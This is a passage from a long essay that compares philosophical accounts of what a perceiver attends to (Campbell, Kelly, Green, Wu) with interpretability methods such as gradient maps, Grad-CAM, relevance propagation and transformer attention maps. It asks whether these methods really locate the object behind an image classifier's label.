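Matthen, responding to a related paper by Green, granted that such principles may explain how vision divides a scene into spatial units, but denied that they explain what it is to see a material object. Both could be right, Green about spatial units and Matthen about seeing material objects. The permissive view seems to fit attention better, since people can attend to a flock or a hand without mistaking it for a separate body. But if the tail, the cat and the pair of birds can all be units, the view still needs an explanation of why a person attends to one of them on a particular occasion.

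### Conscious attention and knowing which thing

John Campbell holds that conscious attention connects a person to a particular thing and enables them to know which thing "that" refers to. The visual system combines features that belong to the same thing, such as its colour and shape, by using what philosophers call a binding parameter. The simplest example is location.

Sean Kelly (2004), in *Reference and Attention*, describes this as a "targets" view. Consciousness picks out an object to think about or act on, and unconscious processing does the rest. Two kinds of brain damage help motivate the view. A patient known as D. F. can't see the shape of a coffee mug but opens her hand to the right width when she picks it up, so conscious experience doesn't have to supply all the details needed for action. People with blindsight can make fairly accurate guesses about things they aren't aware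 of seeing. Campbell argued that they still don't know which thing they are detecting, because they haven't consciously experienced it.

On this account, the passer-by attends to the pair of birds, because her visual system has combined their features into one apparent thing. The slug example supports a similar conclusion. According to *3. Demonstration and Communication*, the speaker picks out the apparently discrete object highlighted in their experience. If someone else can follow the speaker's gesture and find the right kind of object there, the two can communicate about it, even if neither can see that it is really two slugs.

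Kelly doubted that attention is enough for knowing which thing one is attending to, and gave three counterexamples:

- Two identical steel balls hang from one point on the ceiling and whirl around each other too fast to follow. An observer can stare at both and know that there are two, but can't think about one rather than the other.
- A patient with Bálint's syndrome, who can see only one object at a time, looks at a red X and a blue O. For periods of up to ten seconds the patient may see a single blue X. It seems arbitrary whether we call this the X in the wrong colour or the blue thing in the wrong shape.
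- In a version of Grice's mirror case with two identical mugs, attending to the mug doesn't tell the observer whether it is the one in front or the one reflected from behind.

The mug is the weakest of these cases if the question is what a person attends to, because someone can attend to a thing without being able to tell it from a duplicate. The case of Bálint's syndrome is more serious. Kelly suggested that there may be no fact about which object the patient is attending to, and the same could be true of the perched birds. If the passer-by sees the left bird's head and the right bird's tail as belonging to one animal, we have no better reason to say she is attending to the left bird and wrong about its tail than to say she is attending to the right bird and wrong about its head. The remaining option is that she is attending to the pair, but she doesn't know there are two birds.

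Kelly also questioned whether conscious attention is necessary. He imagined a person with blindsight who, after years of feedback from nurses, learns to trust their own guesses as much as other people trust their eyes. Kelly thought such a person might know which object they were detecting, though he wasn't certain. He was prepared to accept that people can normally refer to the things they consciously attend to, but thought this claim too weak to test.

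In *Reference, perception, and attention*, Raftopoulos (2009) accepted that a binding parameter is needed to determine the referent, but denied that forming it requires attention to objects. Campbell had claimed that it does, and also that the referent is settled before the person applies a concept of a kind of thing, such as "bird". Raftopoulos argued that these two claims conflict, because attention to objects brings the person's concepts to bear on visual processing.

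In *Nonconceptual Demonstrative Reference*, Raftopoulos and Müller (2006) placed the crucial step before conscious attention. They argued that processes that segment the scene find a separate, persisting object and open a file for it. For the birds, segmentation would presumably produce one file for one dark shape. But they also held that causation fixes what the file refers to without a description. The argument from parts and wholes therefore applies again, because the surface, each bird and the pair are all among the causes.

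Imogen Dickie gives attention a different role. In *Visual attention fixes demonstrative reference by eliminating referential luck* (2011), she argues for the thesis stated in the title. If a person's attention follows the cat over time, their beliefs about where "that" is and what it is doing will keep matching the cat, and not by luck. This gives a reason to say that the beliefs are about the cat and not about something that resembles it.

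The passer-by's beliefs about the shape's size and outline match the pair of birds in this way. They don't match either bird alone, since each is much smaller than the shape, so the idea seems to select the pair. It works less well for the cat and its tail, because many beliefs fit both equally well. If the cat and its tail are both black and still, then "that is black" and "that is still" are true of either one, and not by luck. "That is thin" might be true only of the tail, but an observer who thinks it could be right about the tail or wrong about the cat. We would already need to know what the thought is about to decide which.

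### Causes that fit a description

A description might distinguish an object from its parts where causation cannot. Green's account of reference in visual attention requires that the object cause the visual system to use the representation appropriately, and that the representation be associated with information about some of the object's geometry and how its parts and wholes are related. The reference is direct, as with a word like "this", but the information helps determine what the representation refers to.

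In *Perceptual Attribution and Perceptual Reference*, Quilty-Dunn and Green explain how this applies to parts. Green argued in 2017 that the visual system must attribute a structural shape to something, because otherwise nothing would distinguish reference to a part from reference to the whole body. For example, a representation of a long, tapering thing fits a cat's tail, while a representation of a body with a head, legs and a tail fits the cat. If only the tail is visible, whether the visual system refers to the tail or the cat would then depend on whether it also represents the hidden body.

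Once the system has picked out an object, it doesn't have to keep relying on shape to refer to it. Quilty-Dunn and Green distinguish the features that first secure reference to a thing from those that maintain it as the thing moves and changes. In their example, an observer watches a chameleon turn from bright chartreuse to dull green and still sees it as the same individual. In tracking experiments, people can typically follow about four moving items among others, and they notice changes of colour and shape better in those items than in the rest. Object files therefore keep information about features but can persist when the features change. Quilty-Dunn and Green conclude that the system uses different features to maintain reference in different contexts.

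Green's two requirements seem to select the pair of birds. The pair causes the passer-by's representation, and the broad outline fits the pair but neither bird. But her visual system may also represent the shape as one connected body, which the pair is not. Green requires the information to concern only some of the object's properties, so the pair might still qualify, but then we need to know how much of the description can be wrong. Tyler Burge has a stricter condition for bodies, which Quilty-Dunn and Green report: the visual system can refer to a body only if it gets some general fact about shape right, such as that the body is bounded or holds together. On that condition, the passer-by might not be referring to any body.

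### Selection for action

Wayne Wu's theory connects the unit to what the person does. Henry, in *Attention as Selection for Action*, explains that people usually perceive many things and could do many things with each of them. To act, they have to select one thing they perceive and one thing to do with it. Wu calls this the many-many problem and thinks attention is the selection that solves it. A reflex differs from an action because it involves no such selection by the person.

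The theory offers an attractive way to distinguish the cat from its tail. Someone who reaches to tug the tail is using their perception of the tail, while someone who calls the cat to dinner is responding to the cat. The unit that guides the passer-by is the pair if she photographs the dark shape, but it may be the beak if she throws crumbs towards what looks like one.

But on Wu's theory, the person selects an input, such as a visual experience, and the original question was which thing that experience is of. The person's action doesn't always answer this question. Someone who photographs the visible tail has also photographed part of the cat, and might describe the result as a picture of the tail or of the cat.

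Henry raised a more general problem. If selection is an action, it requires an earlier selection, and so on without end. If it is a reflex, the person has no part in it. Wu can reply that selection is a component of an action, not a separate behaviour. Henry thought this reply ruled out attending to something for its own sake, which people seem able to do.

He also appealed to evidence about the brain. Some visual neurons respond most strongly to a preferred stimulus. If another stimulus appears in the same receptive field (the region to which the neuron is sensitive), the response falls somewhere between the responses to each alone. When the subject attends to one of the two in order to act on it, the neuron responds almost as if the other weren't there. On the theory Henry favours, attention is this kind of change to the visual state. If so, attention helps to form visual inputs rather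 than choosing from a ready-made set. Henry thought Wu could accept this by treating selection as the result of a process guided by the person's task. The unit might then depend on the task, so a passer-by trying to count birds might see two where another saw one.

### Finer alternatives

A defender of dependence can reply that the argument from parts and wholes considered too few alternatives. Removing the whole cat, as experiments that delete objects from images do, also removes its tail and the tail's surface. But more selective changes can separate them:

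- If the tail moves and the rest of the cat stays as it is, the experience changes.
- If another cat replaces the rest of the animal while the tail remains in place, the experience stays the same.
- If the inside of the tail disappears but its facing surface remains, the experience also stays the same.

The reply partly works, because it shows that the experience depends on the tail but not on the rest of the cat, and on the tail's surface but not its inside. But every test of this kind selects the smaller unit. A cat in full view would fail the test too, because a hollow shell with the same facing surface would look just like it. The test would even select the light that reaches the eye over the surface, which brings back the distality problem. The method therefore suggests that people never see cats, although the defender wanted to explain how they do.

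One of Clarke's examples shows where the defender could resist. Suppose someone has cut the front quarter off a tomato and left it in place, so that it hides the rest. An observer sees only the quarter, although the scene looks just as it would with a whole tomato. The front alone is enough to produce that look, but an observer might still see the whole tomato when it is intact. A defender who says so, however, gives up the rule that a person sees only what survives every replacement.

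The defender could instead leave out far-fetched alternatives such as hollow cats and detached tails, much as Goldman left out irrelevant alternatives in his account of knowledge. But if the tail and the cat are then always present or absent together, removing either gives the same result. Some other set of alternatives might favour the cat, but the defender would need a reason for choosing it. If the reason is that the observer, or the person describing them, is interested in cats, then the selection depends on context, as Clarke and Phillips thought.

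With the birds, finer alternatives give more information. Taking away either bird would change the passer-by's experience. Moving the birds a few centimetres apart without altering either would also change it, because she would then see two shapes, so her experience depends on the distance between the birds as well as on each bird. But this doesn't establish that she is attending to the pair as one unit. Any change to the pair is a change to the left bird, the right bird or their arrangement, so the same alternatives are available whether we describe her as attending to one pair or to two birds close together.

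The defender might instead ask what she would do if the left bird flew away. If her eyes followed it, she would be attending to that bird from then on, but she might still have been attending to the pair before the bird moved.

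## The view that gradient-based maps locate the object

Anyone with access to a classifier can calculate how its class score would respond to a small change in a single pixel, a much finer change than removing a bird or moving a tail. Gradient-based maps display these results, and researchers often use them to locate the object responsible for a label.

Supporters argue that a network that recognises hummingbirds well must respond to evidence of hummingbirds, most of which is usually on the bird. If a map measures how much each pixel counted towards the hummingbird score, its high values should fall mostly on the bird. They test this by comparing maps with boxes or outlines that people have drawn around objects. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, expected that for most objects the pixels on the object would matter most, but accepted that the surroundings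 can contribute too. One of their maps, for a cabbage butterfly, also highlights the leaf.

### The plain gradient map

The simplest map in this family uses the derivative of the class score F with respect to each colour value xᵢ of each pixel. This derivative, ∂F/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which F changes when only xᵢ changes. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, and a single backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for all of them. To get one number per pixel, Sundararajan and colleagues added the absolute values of the three colour derivatives.

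The idea comes from linear models, where the score is a weighted sum of the inputs and the derivative of the score with respect to each input is that input's weight. Interpreting a deep network's derivatives therefore seems a natural extension of interpreting a linear model's weights.

A derivative estimates how the score would change if the image changed very slightly. If the derivative for one colour value on the hummingbird's beak is 0.02, raising that value by 0.1 would raise the score by about 0.002. Removing the bird would change thousands of pixels at once, many of them by a lot, and the derivatives for the original photograph predict the result only if the score keeps changing at the same rate throughout.

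The gradient often doesn't show how much a model's score depends on the object. For example, if someone gradually brightened a bird in a photograph from black to its normal colours, the score for "hummingbird" might climb from 0 to 0.99 by a fifth of normal brightness and stay there. Because the score has saturated, its derivative with respect to the bird's brightness is zero at normal brightness, even though the score would be zero without the bird.

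### The reflex camera

Sundararajan and colleagues found saturation in GoogleNet, a 22-layer classifier. It labelled one photograph "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938, but most of the high-gradient pixels were to the left of the camera or above it. Either the network somehow relied on those pixels, or the gradient was a poor measure of importance.

To decide between these explanations, the researchers blacked out parts of the image to the left of the camera and above it. The probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the classification didn't require those areas. Most high-gradient pixels in the altered image still lay outside the camera. The researchers concluded that the gradient was at fault, and reported that it often missed the relevant pixels in other images too.

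They then scaled each of 30 random ImageNet photographs from black to full brightness. The score flattened in every case, and for most images it did so by about a fifth of full brightness. The scores before conversion to probabilities also flattened, as did the activity in the network's inner layers, so the conversion, which squeezes high values together, could not fully explain the effect. They hypothesized that gradients flatten once the network has learned a feature well, which would explain how an accurate classifier can have uninformative gradients.

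Normalisation hides the problem in a heatmap, since even derivatives close to zero produce a brightest region.

### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in response, collects derivatives from a whole series of images. The series starts from a baseline x′, for which they used a completely black image, and runs in a straight line to the actual photograph x. With a black baseline, every image in between is a dimmed copy of the photograph. The score for one colour value is

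IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. In practice, a program calculates the derivative at many small steps, averages the results, and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's value in the photograph and in the baseline.

The scores over the whole image add up to F(x) − F(x′), the class score of the photograph minus that of the baseline. In the brightening bird example, the derivative is zero for the last four fifths of the path, and the first fifth contributes the full 0.99. For the reflex camera, the pixels on the camera had the highest gradients at low brightness, and the region above it became prominent only later, when the score was hardly changing.

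Sundararajan and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 images with hand-drawn boxes around the objects. Integrated gradients placed a larger share of the total inside the box on 82 of them, with an average difference of 8.4 percentage points, which is a modest improvement. They chose only images in which blacking out the box greatly lowered the score, so they took the network's dependence on the boxed area as given and tested which map reflected it better.

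The changes to the image along the path are larger than those behind a plain gradient, but none of them removes only the object. A dimmed photograph of a garden contains a dimmed hummingbird and a dimmed feeder, and no image on the path has one without the other. The scores also depend on the choice of baseline. A pixel that is already black doesn't differ from a black baseline, so the formula gives it a score of zero, even if it belongs to a black cat that the network couldn't have recognised without it.

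### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which dates from 2017, works with a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. In a convolutional network, the older family of image classifiers that scan a picture with small learned filters, such a layer consists of many feature maps. Each is a coarse grid, often 7 by 7, that records how strongly one learned pattern is present at each place. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, set out the calculation as follows:

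- For each feature map, take the derivative of the class score with respect to every cell, and average these derivatives. The average is the weight of that feature map.
- At each cell, multiply the value of every feature map by its weight and add up the results.
- Replace negative totals with zero, and enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph.

Suppose a photograph shows a hummingbird and a cat on a lawn. One feature map responds to feathers and has a weight of 0.5 for the label "hummingbird", and another responds to fur and has a weight of −0.3. The feather map has a value of 4 at the bird, so the bird's cell scores 2. The fur map has a value of 2 at the cat, so the cat's cell scores −0.6, which becomes zero. The lawn has neither pattern and also scores zero. The finished map highlights the bird but doesn't show that the cat counted against the label while the lawn had no effect.

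Averaging over a whole feature map makes the result smoother than a map of pixel gradients, and the coarse grid produces large, compact blobs. A 7 by 7 grid has cells 32 pixels wide, so it can't trace a beak or the edge of a wing. For transformers, programmers arrange the patch descriptions back into a grid and treat them as feature maps.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation treats the class score as a fixed amount to share out. The output starts with all of it, and each unit in the network passes its share, called relevance, back to the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. In the basic rule, if unit j has activity aⱼ and its connection to unit i has weight wᵢⱼ, it contributes zᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼaⱼ to a total of zᵢ. Its relevance is then

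Rⱼ = Σᵢ (zᵢⱼ / zᵢ) Rᵢ

For example, suppose a unit with a relevance of 6 received contributions of 3 and −1, which total 2. The first input gets 3/2 of the relevance, or 9, and the second gets −1/2, or −3, which still add up to 6. Repeating this for every layer conserves the total relevance, apart from small losses to constant terms in the network, so the pixel scores add up to roughly the class score.

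Conservation means the scores can be read as shares of the class score, but it doesn't guarantee that they are assigned to the right pixels. A rule that gave the whole class score to one corner pixel would still satisfy conservation.

The shares also depend on how the network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that produce the same output for every input and showed that relevance propagation can give them different maps. The difference between the maps can't reflect a difference in counterfactual dependence, because both networks' outputs depend on their inputs in the same way. Integrated gradients avoids this problem because it uses only the derivatives of the output.

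### Adapting the methods to transformers

Transformers complicate relevance propagation because an attention layer uses the same image to compute both the patch descriptions and the weights for mixing them. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) breaks the operations of many transformer designs down into four types and gives each a rule that conserves relevance. In attention layers, it treats the weights as fixed and passes all the relevance back through the descriptions.

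*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar choice about gradients. It divides the derivative of each layer into two parts. The first reflects what the layer does to its input when the attention weights and similar quantities are held fixed, and the second reflects how those quantities would change. DAVE discards the second part because it can amplify tiny fluctuations. The first part alone still shows traces of the patch grid, so DAVE computes it for 50 copies of the image, each altered slightly by flips, rotations, shifts and noise, then undoes the movements and averages the results. Finally, it multiplies the average by the pixel values.

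Changing a pixel on a bird's beak would also change the attention weights. A map computed with those weights held fixed leaves out this effect, so it describes how the network processed the actual photograph but only partly how the output would have differed for another one.

### Pointing games

Researchers usually measure localisation with a pointing game. In the original version, a map scores a hit if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside the annotated object. The energy version measures the share of the map's total score that falls inside the object. In the grid version, the tester combines several photographs into one image and checks whether the map for each label falls on the right photograph.

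Papers that use the same names don't always measure the same thing:

- In the benchmark in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, a hit means that the highest pixel lies in a rectangle around the object. The rectangles cover 59 per cent of the image on average, and a randomly placed point scored 0.61. The energy version uses the exact outline of the object, for which a random map would score only 0.18.
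- Nishankar and colleagues describe a hit in the HiLRP tests as a peak inside the object's outline. But they also give 0.61 as the score for random placement, which fits the rectangles and not the outlines. Their energy version subtracts the area of the rectangle, so that a uniform map scores zero.
- Wróbel and colleagues describe the grid version in their main text as a test of where the highest point falls. In their appendix, they define it as the share of positive scores in the correct quarter of a grid of four photographs. Their energy version measures the share of positive scores inside the rectangle.

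These differences are large enough to change the apparent result. A score of 0.60 is no better than chance if the target is a rectangle and the score is based on one guess from the map, but it is more than three times the chance level if the target is the outline and the score is based on the whole map.

### How well the maps land on objects

Wróbel and colleagues tested DAVE on four transformers with 500 grids, each made of four ImageNet photographs from different classes that the network had classified correctly and with high confidence. A uniform map would put 25 per cent of its scores in the correct quarter. DAVE put 60.2 per cent there for ViT-B/16, 63.5 for DeiT-B/16, 65.8 for DeiT-III-B/16 and 51.3 for a version of DINO, whose main network learned without labels. The next best method in each case was a form of relevance propagation, which scored 58.4, 55.5, 53.8 and 50.0 per cent in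 the same order. Integrated gradients scored between 32 and 40 per cent.

The newer maps respond to the label, but even the best of them put about a third of their positive scores on photographs of something else. Some of those scores may be accurate. Red flowers in a neighbouring photograph, for example, could have raised the model's score for "hummingbird", but the test would still count the map's scores on them as errors.

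On single photographs from the ImageNet validation set, DAVE placed between 78.6 and 83.4 per cent of its positive scores inside the rectangles. It was the best method on three of the four networks, but an older form of relevance propagation did better on ViT-B/16, with 80.8 per cent. The table of results has no score for a uniform map to compare these with. A uniform map would score 59 per cent if the rectangles were as large as those in the other benchmark.

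That benchmark provides the clearest evidence of how much depends on the target. Nishankar and colleagues applied 13 methods to eight networks, using 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines. Grad-CAM scored 1.00 in the pointing game on three networks, Swin-B, MaxViT-S and MobileViT-v2, but the share of its map inside the outline was only 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55. None of the six methods tested on this second measure exceeded 0.60 on any network. That score is far above the 0.18 of a random map, but it still leaves two fifths of the map outside the object.

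The results also varied widely between networks. The plain gradient map scored 0.82 in the pointing game on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 0.58 on MaxViT-S, slightly below chance. Grad-CAM scored 0.98 on ResNet-50 but only 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, which uses a form of attention that needs less computation. The correlation between two networks' rankings of the methods averaged 0.35 across all pairs, where 1 means identical rankings. A good score on one network is therefore weak evidence that the same method will locate objects in another.

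The HiLRP study reports the same pointing scores for Grad-CAM as the benchmark but gives the sample as 100 images, so the scores may come from fewer than 1,000. Both papers find that Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT, but they explain the failure differently. The HiLRP study attributes it to the lack of a final grid of features, whereas the benchmark found a 7 by 7 grid there and attributes the failure to how evenly the activity is spread over it. In a separate test of 1,000 images in the HiLRP study, Grad-CAM scored 0.52 on EfficientViT.

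HiLRP itself scored 0.94 in that test. On PVT-v2, another transformer, it scored 0.96 against Grad-CAM's 0.85. It also scored best on both networks with 1,000 images from a different collection, PASCAL VOC. But on ViT-B it scored 0.70, while Grad-CAM scored 0.93.

For a stricter comparison, Nishankar and colleagues measured how much of HiLRP's positive relevance falls inside the rectangle beyond what a uniform map would put there. They included a control that ignores both the network and the photograph and simply draws a soft bright blob in the middle of every image. On 1,000 images, the shares above the uniform level of 0.591 were:

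| Network | HiLRP | Grad-CAM | Central blob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.159 | 0.179 | 0.137 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.211 | 0.124 | 0.137 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.200 | −0.049 | 0.137 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.203 | 0.217 | 0.137 |

HiLRP beat the centred blob on all four networks, so its maps contain information about where the object is. The margin was only 2 to 7 percentage points because people tend to photograph things in the middle of the frame. On two other common measures of overlap, the blob did better than HiLRP on every network. The blob also scored a perfect 1.00 in the simple pointing game, so a high score there doesn't show whether a map has located the object or always points at the centre.

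These scores do not establish whether a map that falls on the object also shows that the output depends on that object.

### Scenes with objects of different classes

A map could score well by highlighting whatever stands out in a photograph, regardless of the label. Changing the label and checking whether the map changes can rule this out. Sundararajan and colleagues did this informally with a photograph that GoogleNet had misclassified. It contained one object that matched the network's label and another that matched the correct label, and the map for each label emphasised the matching object. For a second misclassified photograph, the maps for "mantis" and "cricket" were largely the same, and both emphasised the cricket.

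*What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) presents BiCAM, a method for transformers that is related to Grad-CAM, keeps negative scores and was designed for scenes of this kind. Many transformers have an extra token, alongside the patches, from which the classifier computes its scores. For each patch, BiCAM multiplies the attention weight from this token to the patch by a measure of how far the patch's content pushes the class score up or down, then adds up the results over the last two thirds of the layers. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" is positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra, and the map for "zebra" is the reverse.

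Su and Luo tested BiCAM on scenes from PASCAL VOC and COCO, two collections of photographs that often contain several kinds of object. They turned each map into a mask and compared it with the annotated area, dividing the area the two share by the area they cover together. The positive part of BiCAM scored 0.370 on VOC and 0.297 on COCO, while the best rival method, AGCAM, scored 0.356 and 0.281. The negative part, which should fall on the other objects, scored 0.259 and 0.114. Su and Luo don't report how many images these figures come from.

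BiCAM's lead over AGCAM is small and depends on a setting that controls how sharply the attention weights peak. Su and Luo compared values of this setting on VOC itself. BiCAM scored 0.370 with the value they chose, but 0.105 with the next lower value and 0.206 with the next higher one, both well below AGCAM. The results support the claim that signed maps can separate objects of different classes, but they are weak evidence that BiCAM does so better than other methods.

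Su and Luo caution that a negative score on the zebra describes only how the "tusker" score would respond to infinitesimal changes, not what would happen if the zebra were absent. Readers could easily mistake it for a claim that "tusker" would have scored higher without the zebra.

In HiLRP, Nishankar and colleagues tested whether maps follow the label by making two maps for each of 100 ImageNet-S photographs, one for the network's chosen label and one for the label it ranked last. The average relevance on the object was positive in the first map and negative in the second for every photograph, on all three networks they tested. On Swin-B, the two maps had a correlation of −0.988, so their large values were in the same place and only the sign, which some heatmaps discard, distinguished them.

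Grad-CAM maps have no negative values, but they can still vary with the label, as they did on Swin-B and PVT-v2. On EfficientViT-B2, the map for the least likely label put slightly more weight on the object than the map for the chosen label.

### Several objects of one class

Changing the label can separate an elephant from a zebra but not two hummingbirds, because the classifier computes a single "hummingbird" score for the whole photograph. Every map described above starts from that score. It can show how much the pixels on each bird contributed to the score, but the score isn't specific to either bird.

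A map might nevertheless highlight only one of the two birds. Suppose the left bird alone would give a score of 0.90 and the right bird alone 0.89, and the network takes the larger of the two. A plain gradient map then highlights only the left bird, because a tiny change to the right bird doesn't affect the score. Integrated gradients with a black baseline does the same if each bird's score rises in proportion to its brightness. The left bird's score is higher at every step of the path, so it gets the full 0.90 and the right bird gets nothing. Yet removing the left bird would lower the network's score only to 0.89. The map appears to identify a particular bird, but it highlights the left one only because its score is 0.01 higher.

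For a network that averages evidence over the whole image, the map would highlight both birds. This wouldn't show that the network represents them as a pair, or even as two things, since ten birds or one large bird could produce the same average.

The 2026 tests can't measure how often either of these happens. Wróbel and colleagues built each grid from four different classes, so no grid has two photographs of the same class. When a single photograph has several rectangles for its label, they merge the rectangles into one target. The outlines in ImageNet-S mark all the pixels of a class, so two hummingbirds would form one target there too, and the rectangle around them would include the gap between them. In the BiCAM tests, the target is the class being mapped, so a second zebra wouldn't count as a different object. A map that fell entirely on the left bird, entirely on the right bird or equally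 on both could get the same energy score in any of these tests.

A gradient map for the left bird alone requires an output specific to that bird. An object detector provides one because it draws a box around each object it finds and scores each box separately, so one can calculate the gradient of the left bird's score. But the detector has already singled out the bird by drawing the box, and the gradient map only shows which pixels counted towards that box's score.

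## The view that attention maps locate the object

When a photograph shows two hummingbirds, a map of the classifier's "hummingbird" score isn't about either one in particular. With a vision-language model, which takes an image and a text and writes an answer, the text can specify "the bird on the left". The model assigns attention weights to parts of the image as it processes those words. If most of the weight falls on the left bird, it seems natural to conclude that the model has picked out that bird.

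Supporters of this view can add that attention weights, unlike gradients, are part of the computation that leads to the output.

### Queries, keys and values

A transformer processes a series of tokens, such as image patches or pieces of words, and stores a description of each one as a vector, or list of numbers. In every attention operation, it multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, set out the rest of the calculation:

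- Take the dot product of one token's query with the key of every token, and divide each result by √d, where d is the length of these vectors. This gives a raw score for each token, which is high if its key points in the same direction as the query.
- Apply the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each raw score and divides by the total. The results are the attention weights, which are all positive and add up to one.
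- Multiply each token's value by its weight and add up the results.

For all tokens at once, the formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. The network then adds the result for each token to that token's existing description.

Suppose a transformer updates one token from three patches, which show a beak, a feeder and some plain sky:

| Patch | Raw score | e to that power | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
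| Beak | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 | (5, 2) | (0.571, 0.228) |
| Feeder | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 | (1, 4) | (0.042, 0.168) |
| Sky | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 | (0.01, 0) | (0.008, 0.000) |

The update is the sum of the last column, (0.621, 0.396). The sky has 84 per cent of the weight, so it would be by far the brightest patch on an attention map, but it contributes almost nothing to the update because its value is close to zero.

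The sky's weight affects the update indirectly by leaving less weight for the other patches. Without the sky, the same raw scores would give the beak a weight of 0.73 and the feeder 0.27, and the update would be about six times as large. A large weight on an empty patch can therefore keep an update small.

### From weights to a map

Many vision transformers compute their class scores from an extra token, called the classification token, which starts out the same for every image and gathers information from the patches layer by layer. An attention map shows the weights that this token gives to the patches, arranged in the original grid and enlarged to the size of the photograph.

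Each layer has several attention heads, which perform the calculation in parallel with different matrices. The common model ViT-B/16 has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a single photograph yields 144 maps. Researchers can show the map from a single head or average the maps across a layer, usually the last. Averaging can hide a useful head. If one head puts 0.60 of its weight on a bird and the other eleven each put 0.05 there, the average is about 0.10.

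By the last layer, the vector in a patch's position already contains information from other patches, so a weight on that position isn't simply a weight on what the patch shows. To account for this, attention rollout averages the heads in each layer, adds the identity matrix to represent the part of each vector that bypasses attention, and multiplies the matrices of all the layers together. For example, if the classification token gives patch A a weight of 0.5 in the second layer, and patch A gives patch B a weight of 0.6 in the first, this route adds 0.3 to patch B's score.

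Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) point out in *There is More to Attention* that rollout uses no information from the output layer. Rollout therefore produces the same map for every label, and can't show which parts of a photograph counted towards "hummingbird" and which towards "cat". It also ignores the values, so it would treat the sky in the example as the main source of the update.

### Outlines learned without labels

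Early support for the view came from DINO, a 2021 method for training vision transformers without labels showing what is in each photograph or where the objects are. A student network learns to match a teacher network's output when the two receive differently cropped and altered versions of the same photograph.

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) describes DINO's attention maps as clear and free of artefacts, and says such features made later methods for finding objects possible. One of these methods, LOST, improved object discovery accuracy by 15 per cent. Another, TokenCut, separates objects from their background without training on outlines.

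A map that follows an object's outline, from a network never trained on outlines, is good evidence that the network separates foreground from background. But DINO's training involves no class score, so its maps can't show that a label depends on the object. If there were two hummingbirds, an outline around the foreground would also include both.

### Three heads that follow a description

Vision-language models provide stronger evidence, because the text specifies which object the map should fall on. In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied ten of these models without retraining them. They looked at attention from the last text token to the image, because that token can gather information from the whole description. Averaged over all heads, the maps were sparse and noisy, but a few heads consistently highlighted what the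 text described.

To find these heads, the researchers used 1,000 random pairs of images and descriptions from RefCOCO, a collection in which each description refers to something in a photograph. The selection had three steps:

- Add up the weight that each head gives to the image, average this over the pairs, and discard the heads with low averages. For the model LLaVA-1.5-7B, the cut-off was 0.24.
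- In each remaining map, mark the patches with above-average weight and group neighbouring ones into clusters. Then calculate the spatial entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is cluster i's share of the marked patches. A single cluster gives 0, and four equal clusters give about 1.39.
- For each pair, select the ten heads with the lowest entropy, and rank all heads by how often this selects them.

Kang and colleagues used the annotated outlines of the objects only after selecting the heads, and found that the attention maps of higher-ranked heads overlapped more with the described objects. The rank correlation was above 0.7 in every model.

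They then smoothed and added the maps of the top three heads, kept the brightest area, and drew a rectangle around it. A rectangle counted as correct if its overlap with the annotated one was at least half of the area the two covered together. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, 87.2 per cent of the rectangles on RefCOCO's validation set were correct. Ferret-13B, a related model trained specifically to draw boxes, scored 89.5 per cent, and the best earlier method without such training scored 65.0 per cent.

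The selection needed both criteria. The score fell to 23.9 per cent with only the total weight on the image, and was 31.3 per cent with only the entropy. Choosing three heads separately for each image gave 67.4 per cent, because a compact cluster in one image may have nothing to do with the text. Consistency over many images links these heads to the descriptions.

These maps come closer to identifying a single object than any map of a class score, since they can often distinguish between similar objects in one photograph. But in one case, when the description was "third from right" in a row of bananas, the attention covered both the third and the fourth.

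Two other studies offer some evidence that a model's answer can depend on the highlighted object, which a good fit alone doesn't establish. In examples from *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026), blocking a small set of heads removed most of the attention on the described object, and the model drew its box in the wrong place. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) reports a test on questions about small details in large images. Masking the regions that the model's grounding component attended to most lowered accuracy from 83.8 to 36.5 per cent, while masking the same number of random regions lowered it only to 77.7 per cent.

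### Bright patches in the background

DINO's successor, DINOv2, performs very well on standard benchmarks, but its attention maps often contain isolated bright spots in the background. In 2024, Timothée Darcet and colleagues linked these spots to image patches whose output vectors have an unusually high norm, or length. They proposed that large vision transformers reuse patches with redundant content to store information about the whole image. They added a few empty tokens, called registers, for the network to use instead. They reported that registers removed the spots and kept performance the same or slightly improved it.

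If this explanation is right, a transformer may depend heavily on the vector at a background position without depending on what the background looks like. For example, the vector at a patch of lawn that appears bright in the attention map could hold information about the hummingbird.

Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the work with DINO, DINOv2 and two other families of vision transformer, OpenCLIP and DeiT3. They confirmed that high-norm patches in the largest DINOv2 model tend to be in uninformative areas, where such patches were about 2.5 times as likely to occur as normal ones. But two of the original claims did not hold for every model:

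- High-norm patches are not limited to large models. They also occur in small versions of DeiT3 and OpenCLIP, and OpenCLIP-B has about as many as the larger OpenCLIP-H, or more. DINO and DINOv2-B were the exceptions.
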